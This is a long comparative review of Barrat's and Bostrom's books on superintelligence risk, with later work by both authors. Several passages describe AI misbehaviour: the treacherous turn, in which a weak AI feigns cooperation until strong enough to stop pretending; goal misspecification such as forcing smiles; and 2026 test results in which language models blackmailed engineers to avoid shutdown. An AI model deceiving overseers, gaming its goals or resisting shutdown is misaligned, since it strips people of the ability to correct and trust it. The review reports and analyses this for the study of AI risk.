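| Motivation selection | Augmentation | Start with a mind that has decent motives and make it smarter | The motives may not survive the change |

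Bostrom regards capability control as a temporary aid. People would eventually want to use the machine's abilities, and their safety would then depend on its goals.

Testing is a poor guide to a machine's goals because of what Bostrom calls the treacherous turn. A weak AI with bad goals has reason to cooperate, since its makers would otherwise correct it or switch it off. It may cooperate even better as it becomes more intelligent, until it is strong enough to stop pretending. Goertzel sees no reason to think such a turn especially likely, and suggests studying the conditions for it in systems less intelligent than people. That would be useful, but a system might pass such tests only because it is too simple to plan a deception, a limit its successors might not have.

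Under direct specification, a machine can achieve the goal it was given in a way its makers did not intend. If they tell a superintelligence to make us smile, Bostrom says, it might paralyze our facial muscles into permanent smiles. If they forbid it to touch the muscles, it might stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. Each correction rules out one bad solution but leaves others. The machine may understand what its makers meant and still not do it, because the goal they gave it was to produce smiles.

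Barrat makes a similar point about Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, the first of which forbids robots from injuring humans. He asks what "injure" means, and what "human" means once people have machine parts in their bodies. Goertzel replies that such examples apply only to simple designs with an explicit goal, and that an AI might learn human values by living among people, though he accepts that it could still learn the wrong lessons.

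Bostrom also asks what kind of machine people should build. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a command and waits for the next, while a sovereign acts on its own to pursue broad, long-term aims. A tool is meant to be ordinary software with no aims. The oracle is the easiest to confine, but its answers could manipulate the people who read them, and whoever owned it would gain enormous power. A genie seems safer than a sovereign because its owner can stop giving orders, but carrying out an order as the owner intended would require much of the understanding and good will that would make a sovereign safe. Even a tool could be dangerous if it searched so powerfully for solutions that it found a harmful plan nobody had thought to exclude.

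Bostrom finds indirect normativity the most promising way to choose the machine's values. The makers would give the machine a method for finding the values instead of a list of them. It might, for instance, work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. The idea is Yudkowsky's, and it offers a way around a problem that stops Barrat. In Smithsonian magazine's *What Happens When Artificial Intelligence Turns On Us?*, Barrat says that moral norms vary between cultures and change over time, and asks how we could program a machine to protect life when we cannot agree on when life begins. Under Bostrom's proposal we would not have to agree beforehand, but we would still have to decide whose wishes count and what to do if better-informed people kept disagreeing, and then express all of this in a form a machine could follow.

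### What the authors recommend

In the Smithsonian interview, Barrat mentions a possible remedy, Omohundro's "scaffolding" approach. People prove that an AI is safe, then use it to help build a more capable one, which must also be provably safe, and so on. This could work because, as Omohundro notes on his website, Self-Aware Systems, even a superintelligence cannot break the rules of mathematical proof. But a proof shows only that a system satisfies a written definition of safety, so the approach still faces the difficulty of direct specification.

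Barrat also wants a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency that includes companies, and a conference like the one at Asilomar, California, in the 1970s, where biologists who had suspended their work on recombinant DNA agreed on safety rules. By 2017 he was putting his hopes in public pressure. In Mountain Beltway's *A conversation with James Barrat*, he says that enough informed citizens could force businesses to consider safety and would vote for measures to promote it.

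Barrat himself says the main obstacle is that companies will not want to share their secrets with competitors, nor armies with foreign powers. Goertzel adds that AGI would be harder to regulate than nuclear weapons, which require special materials and expensive machinery and have few immediate commercial uses. Berke, who reviews both books and one by Kurzweil in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, is more hopeful about cooperation. She complains that all three authors neglect earlier technologies, including nuclear weapons, whose worst predicted consequences people averted partly by deliberately cooperating.

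Baum admired Barrat's book but regretted that only about half a chapter covered what anyone could do. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, complained of a sense of hopelessness. Baum thinks people can either design safe AI or refrain from designing dangerous AI, and that the second is possible because nobody gains from human extinction. That is true, but competitors still face the pressure Good described, since each may believe that its own machine will be safe or that a rival's will be worse.

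Bostrom gives far more space to solutions than Barrat does, yet Brundage makes a similar complaint about him. Brundage credits Bostrom with explaining why naive approaches to safe design would fail, but finds few concrete policy suggestions. For example, Bostrom recommends slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones without saying much about which technologies he means or how to do this. He also wants AI projects to cooperate, but does not explain how to get competing companies to invest in one another.

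Bostrom alarms Goertzel when he is more specific, suggesting that an international project to build safe superintelligence might have to isolate its scientists physically and allow them a single supervised channel to the outside world. Goertzel, who develops AGI as open-source software, sees this as entrusting humanity's future to a tiny elite. He quotes the Ethiopian writer Hruy Tsegaye, who calls such restrictions "the highway to tyranny" and asks who would control the few people in charge. Bostrom's principle that superintelligence should benefit all of humanity does not answer Tsegaye's question, because a secretive project could endorse the principle without following it.

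### Training values into machines

Motivation selection was a set of ideas in 2014, but developers now train language models to behave well and measure the results, though these systems fall short of the superintelligence in either book. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) starts from the finding that, in tests using fictional scenarios, models from several companies had sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down.

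Marcus had said that machines showed no such tendencies, and Barrat had predicted that they would. But Kutasov and colleagues attribute the blackmail to too little safety training for situations in which the older Claude models could act, rather than to Omohundro's mechanism. They think the models fell back on what they had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about badly behaved AIs, and continued the test as if it were the start of a dramatic story. Two results support this explanation. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, and training on new stories about admirable AIs reduced the misbehavior. So a machine can apparently act as if it has a drive for self-preservation without having worked out that survival serves its goals.

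The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations much like those in the tests, which lowered its average rate of misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included good ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%. The most efficient training data consisted of conversations in which a user, rather than the AI, faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. This data worked as well as the best training on test-like cases with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better on a separate, broader assessment.

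This gives some support to Goertzel's hope that machines could absorb values and not merely obey a formula. It also supports part of Bostrom's worry about tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on cases resembling the blackmail test, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models. Even if it wasn't hiding its intentions, its good score was a less reliable guide to its behavior elsewhere than it appeared to be.

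*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason for caution. It found that two models can end up with different values after identical alignment training if they were previously trained on different documents about how they should behave. Kutasov and colleagues also consider it risky to train directly on cases like the test. In their experiments, this reduced misbehavior on the test but not on separate automated audits, so the test became worse at detecting the problems that remained. Good behavior in familiar cases matters least for Bostrom's purposes, because a superintelligence could do things that no earlier system could, in situations nobody had trained it for.

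## Tone, audience and how reviewers and readers ranked the books

Barrat and Bostrom both want people to solve the problem of controlling superintelligent AI before anyone builds it, and each opens his book with a story about leaving this too late.

### The prisoner and the owl

In Barrat's Busy Child scenario, the AI's makers don't try to make it friendly because it has always seemed harmless. Once it is far more intelligent than they are, they begin to wonder whether they have missed their chance. The sparrows in *The unfinished fable of the sparrows* (Bostrom, 2014) are about to make the same mistake. Tired of building nests, they decide to find an owl egg and raise the owl as a helper. A one-eyed sparrow called Scronkfinkle asks whether they should learn to tame owls first. An elder replies that taming sounds very difficult, so they should start with the egg. While the rest of the flock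 searches for one, two or three sparrows stay behind to work on taming. They have no owl to practice on, and they fear the others will return before they have finished.

Barrat writes in the present tense and casts "you" as a prisoner who might promise the mice on guard a recipe for cheese torte. He then describes the end of the world, in which microscopic machines take people apart "like a bloody rash", and asks what our screams would sound like to the AI. Bostrom's fable about sparrows is a few hundred words long and mildly funny. It is concerned only with which of two jobs the sparrows should do first, and it ends before the flock comes back, without any deaths.

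Barrat's meaning is unmistakable, but a newcomer might read Bostrom's fable as a warning about the folly of subduing nature. Eden (2026), in *Book Review*, thinks the fable "should be the end of the discussion". But it works only if a superintelligence would be like an owl, strong and with interests that conflict with ours, and Bostrom needs several chapters to argue for that. Barrat's story assumes just as much, but its detail makes the assumptions harder to notice.

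### How sure each author sounds

Barrat calls human extinction "not just possible, but likely" unless people start preparing very carefully. Near the start of *Our Final Invention*, he says he became convinced that experts who never questioned AI's safety "were suffering from delusions".

Bostrom expects to have made many mistakes, as Brundage notes. In his preface, he says the book is probably "seriously wrong and misleading" and apologizes for the "unsightly smudge" of words like "possibly" and "might", each of which he says he placed with care. But he thinks the alternative views are worse, including the usual one that people can ignore superintelligence for now, and he ends the book by calling the problem "the essential task of our age".

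The qualifiers matter because the argument has many steps, and a reader could find each step of Barrat's version probable but still disagree with his "likely". If each of the six premises that both books need is 80% likely, given the ones before it, the chance that all six are true is only about 26%. For the conclusion to be as likely as not, each premise would have to be about 89% likely.

According to Berke, Barrat argues that even a low probability of extinction is more urgent than a fairly certain but moderate harm. A 26% chance of extinction would be far more than that argument needs. In a February 2014 review on the Bayesian Investor blog, the reviewer complained that Barrat seems interested only in readers who can be convinced that a badly designed AGI means almost certain doom. The reviewer wanted to know whether someone who puts the chance of an AGI conquering the world at 1% should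 worry too.

Summaries of Bostrom's argument easily lose its caution. In *Machine Smart*, a 2015 review in Issues in Science and Technology, Dan Gordon writes that Bostrom expects a machine to improve itself within "seconds or hours or days, not months or years". This omits the moderate takeoff, which Bostrom also takes seriously. Gordon adds that Bostrom expects software copies of human brains to arrive before other kinds of AI, although Brundage reports that Bostrom defends AI as the most plausible route to superintelligence.

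### Barrat's replicators

Barrat also frightens readers with numbers, and one set of them is wrong. He imagines the escaped AI using nano assemblers, hypothetical microscopic machines that build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves. He writes that if each copy took a minute and a half, there would be more than 68 billion assemblers after ten hours, and they would outweigh the earth in just under two days.

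At Barrat's rate of one doubling every 90 seconds, ten hours allows 400 doublings, which would produce a 121-digit number, far greater than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Reaching 68 billion takes only 36 doublings (2^36 is about 68.7 billion), or 54 minutes at that rate. For 36 doublings to fill ten hours, each would have to take 1,000 seconds, or nearly 17 minutes.

These figures match a passage in K. Eric Drexler's 1986 book on nanotechnology, *Engines of Creation*, which Freitas and Merkle quote at length in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004). Drexler assumes a replicator of a billion atoms that assembles a million atoms a second, so it copies itself in 1,000 seconds, "or a bit over fifteen minutes", and after ten hours there are over 68 billion. Barrat probably took the total from Drexler, or from a retelling like the one in the magazine COMPUTE! (1987), and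 misplaced a decimal point, so that fifteen minutes became one and a half. Repeated doubling magnifies small changes, and even rounding Drexler's 1,000 seconds down to fifteen minutes allows 40 doublings in ten hours and raises the total to about 1.1 trillion.

The slip doesn't undermine Barrat's argument. If the atoms in Drexler's replicator weigh about as much as carbon, the replicators need some 138 doublings to outweigh the earth. That takes about 38 hours at Drexler's rate, which agrees with Barrat's "near the end of two days", and about three and a half hours at Barrat's. Whether the replicators could find enough energy and material to keep doubling matters much more than how long each copy takes. Still, Barrat seems to have borrowed the figures without recalculating them, so his other figures are worth checking.

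In *Reading List* (2013), a reviewer at the website Fourmilab caught another error, Barrat's reference to "Newton's second law of thermodynamics". Newton's second law is about force, not thermodynamics. The reviewer still thought the book was well researched and found no mistake that invalidated its argument.

### Which book reviewers preferred

Brundage gives the clearest verdict for Bostrom in a 2015 review for the journal *Futures*, calling *Superintelligence* "by far the best work on these issues to date". He names Barrat's book, along with conference papers and edited volumes, as an example of the earlier literature, and finds Bostrom's "markedly more up-to-date, clear, rigorous, and comprehensive". Barrat's book came out only nine months before Bostrom's, so Bostrom's can't have been much more up to date. Brundage also says nothing specific about Barrat's book, so he is ranking Bostrom's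 above the earlier literature as a whole, not comparing the two in detail.

The claim about rigor matters most because neither author invented most of his ideas. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* says Bostrom's contribution was to bring the rigor of analytic philosophy to a "messy corpus of ideas" from the margins of academic thought. The Bayesian Investor reviewer thinks Barrat's presentation of Yudkowsky's ideas is slightly more organized but less rigorous than Yudkowsky's own. He was disappointed, for example, that all of Barrat's examples of an advanced people meeting a less advanced one involve Europeans and Native Americans, and he suggested adding Japan's reopening to the West and the meeting of humans and Neanderthals.

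But some readers doubt that Bostrom is as rigorous as he seems. In a 2015 Goodreads review of *Superintelligence*, a software engineer called Joseph writes that the book's mathematical symbols give "only a veneer of formalism", because nobody can yet define the quantities they stand for. This is a fair criticism of the equation for takeoff speed, but less so of the chapters on control, which contain little mathematics. Joseph liked those chapters better, while Gordon took the opposite view. He considered the overall argument serious but called the long discussion of a superintelligence's goals "a hash" of game theory and speculation.

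Berke, writing in *Strategic Studies Quarterly* in 2016, sees different uses for the books and does not rank them. She treats Barrat and Kurzweil as "complementary correctives", since Kurzweil explains how people are approaching AI and Barrat explains the hazards. Bostrom, she says, "requires more thought from the reader" but supplies a framework and a vocabulary that let both sides discuss the same questions. On her account, someone who read only Barrat would get one side of the debate, while someone who read only Bostrom would understand what the debate was about.

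The blogger at Mountain Beltway, who read Bostrom first, considers Barrat's book the better introduction. His post, *Our Final Invention, by James Barrat*, says that most chapters read like magazine articles that describe the experts' personalities and where Barrat met them. He also thinks Barrat concentrates on how hard a superintelligence would be to control, while Bostrom also covers other matters, such as the rights of superhuman minds. Barrat's chapter on Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, made the blogger realize how quickly a long power cut would stop food deliveries. He recommends reading Barrat's first chapter, then the rest of the book, and then Bostrom.

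The same qualities irritated the Bayesian Investor reviewer, who found many of the digressions questionable and apparently "designed to entertain". On the Goodreads page for the Italian edition, *La nostra invenzione finale*, Chris Via agrees with Mountain Beltway about where to start but advises stopping there, because the opening is "virtually the whole book". That is unfair to the chapter on Good, which contains something no other author had found, but Via is right that Barrat states his main argument in full by the end of the first chapter.

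Mountain Beltway suggests Tim Urban's two essays on the blog Wait But Why for readers with no time for either book. The second essay, *The AI Revolution* (Urban, 2015), begins with a quotation from Bostrom. Erik, a scientist and engineer who reviewed *Our Final Invention* on Goodreads in 2017, chose it as the pessimistic book in a reading program inspired by one of Urban's posts.

Erik complains that Barrat quotes experts and then disagrees with them without good reason, and he disputes the idea that an AI would want people for their atoms. The earth's crust and upper mantle contain over 60 million gigatons of carbon, he writes, while all living things contain at most 1,000. A machine in search of carbon would do much better with limestone. This is a good answer to the claim that we would be worth harvesting, but it doesn't address Barrat's replicator story, in which waste heat from converting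 everything else would kill anyone the machines had not already taken apart.

### Endorsements, sales and ratings

Several of the people who praised these books had ties to them. Baum reviewed *Our Final Invention* favorably, though he also found fault with it. He says in the review that he knew Barrat personally and that Barrat sent him a free advance copy in the hope of a review. The book also cites Baum's research. Muehlhauser praises it more strongly on the publisher's page, calling it "the best book yet written" on what he considers the century's most important problem. He was running MIRI, whose work the book makes seem urgent. He wrote the praise before *Superintelligence* came out, so it isn't evidence that he preferred Barrat to Bostrom.

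Bostrom had a more powerful supporter in Elon Musk, who recommended the book and, by the time of Brundage's review, had donated $10 million to research on AI safety. Of that, $1.5 million was to go to a center led by Bostrom. Musk's recommendation doesn't help to rank the books, because the book-summary service Shortform lists him as recommending Barrat's book too.

*Superintelligence* became a *New York Times* best-seller, which the science writer Brian Clegg had not expected. In a Goodreads review dated July 1, 2014, he called it "a magnificent conception" but said it was not really popular science, and that after the first few chapters it would suit students of philosophy or AI better than general readers. He may still have been right about who would finish it, since sales figures don't show that. Barrat's publisher planned a first printing of 25,000 copies, according to the page for Barrat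 on the book site Litsy.

Goodreads ratings give a rough comparison of the two books' readers.

| | *Our Final Invention*, March 2026 | *Superintelligence*, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,932 | 21,628 |
| Average out of five | 3.72 | 3.85 |
| Four or five stars | 61% | 67% |
| One or two stars | 11% | 8% |
| Written reviews | 479 | 2,052 |

On Goodreads, Bostrom's book has more than five times as many ratings as Barrat's, but its average is only 0.13 stars higher. The averages come from different people, who chose their books for different reasons, so such a small gap is weak evidence of which one a given reader would prefer. Bostrom's book clearly reached far more people there, although reviewers found it harder to read.

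### What they have written since

Barrat's British publisher reissued *Our Final Invention* with a new preface after ten years. On its page for Barrat, the publisher credits the book with predicting much of the "intelligence explosion" now "ripping through our culture". This stretches the term, which Good used to mean machines designing better machines, not the sudden popularity of AI products.

St. Martin's published Barrat's next book on AI, *The Intelligence Explosion*, on September 16, 2025. Barrat (2025) spends three chapters on the explosion itself, after others on generative AI. He is gloomier than before and, according to the Publishers Weekly review, says outright that he doesn't "think we're going to make it". The reviewer found few alternative perspectives in the book and thought it "frightens more than it convinces". The Bayesian Investor reviewer had made a similar complaint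 in 2014, that Barrat was not curious enough about why experts disagreed. Gary Marcus, who had called part of the first book glib, endorsed the second: "James Barrat is right; we are not prepared". Omohundro also praised it, but added that he believes the problems have solutions.

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom turned to what might happen if things went well. *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning* (Al-Sibai, 2025) describes it as a book about life after AI has fixed everything. Oxford closed Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in 2024. He has also written a working paper proposing open global investment as a way to govern AGI, which sounds very different from the isolated project he considered in 2014.

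Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a fatal condition than like Russian roulette. The condition is ordinary mortality, which kills about 170,000 people a day. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. With superintelligence, medicine might keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If launching it immediately has a probability x of killing everyone, it still raises life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which holds for any risk below about 97%. This limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year estimate. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

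For many of the cases he models, Bostrom recommends moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). When he assumes that safety improves with time, the best delay before launch is typically a few years, and longer if the initial risk is very high and safety work is slow.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* counts only the interests of people who already exist. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom treated reducing existential risk as the main moral priority from an impersonal point of view, which also counts people who might live later. He notes in the new paper that even very long delays can be best from that point of view if they make extinction less likely. When he posted the paper online, he also warned that it leaves out other important factors. So he has not withdrawn the book's argument, but he has chosen to publish the part of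 the calculation that favors building superintelligence.

Olle Haggstrom, a longtime writer on AI risk, calls the paper an argument for accelerationism, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. News coverage has been less careful than the paper. IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* (2026) puts the 1,400-year figure in its headline, although the paper uses it as an assumption about what medicine could achieve, not a prediction.

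Barrat and Bostrom have moved apart, mainly over what to do about the danger. In *How To Maintain Dominance Over Artificial Intelligence*, Barrat calls for clear standards and precautions so that people can keep control. Bostrom still accepts that a superintelligence might kill everyone, but in his simple model even a likely catastrophe doesn't justify never building one. The model assumes that people would live another 1,400 years on average if the launch went well. Even with a 60% chance of extinction, launching would therefore give people now alive an average of 560 more years, compared with 40 if nobody ever launched. To answer this, Barrat would have to dispute the 1,400 years or insist on counting the people who would never be born, because showing that extinction is likely would not be enough.
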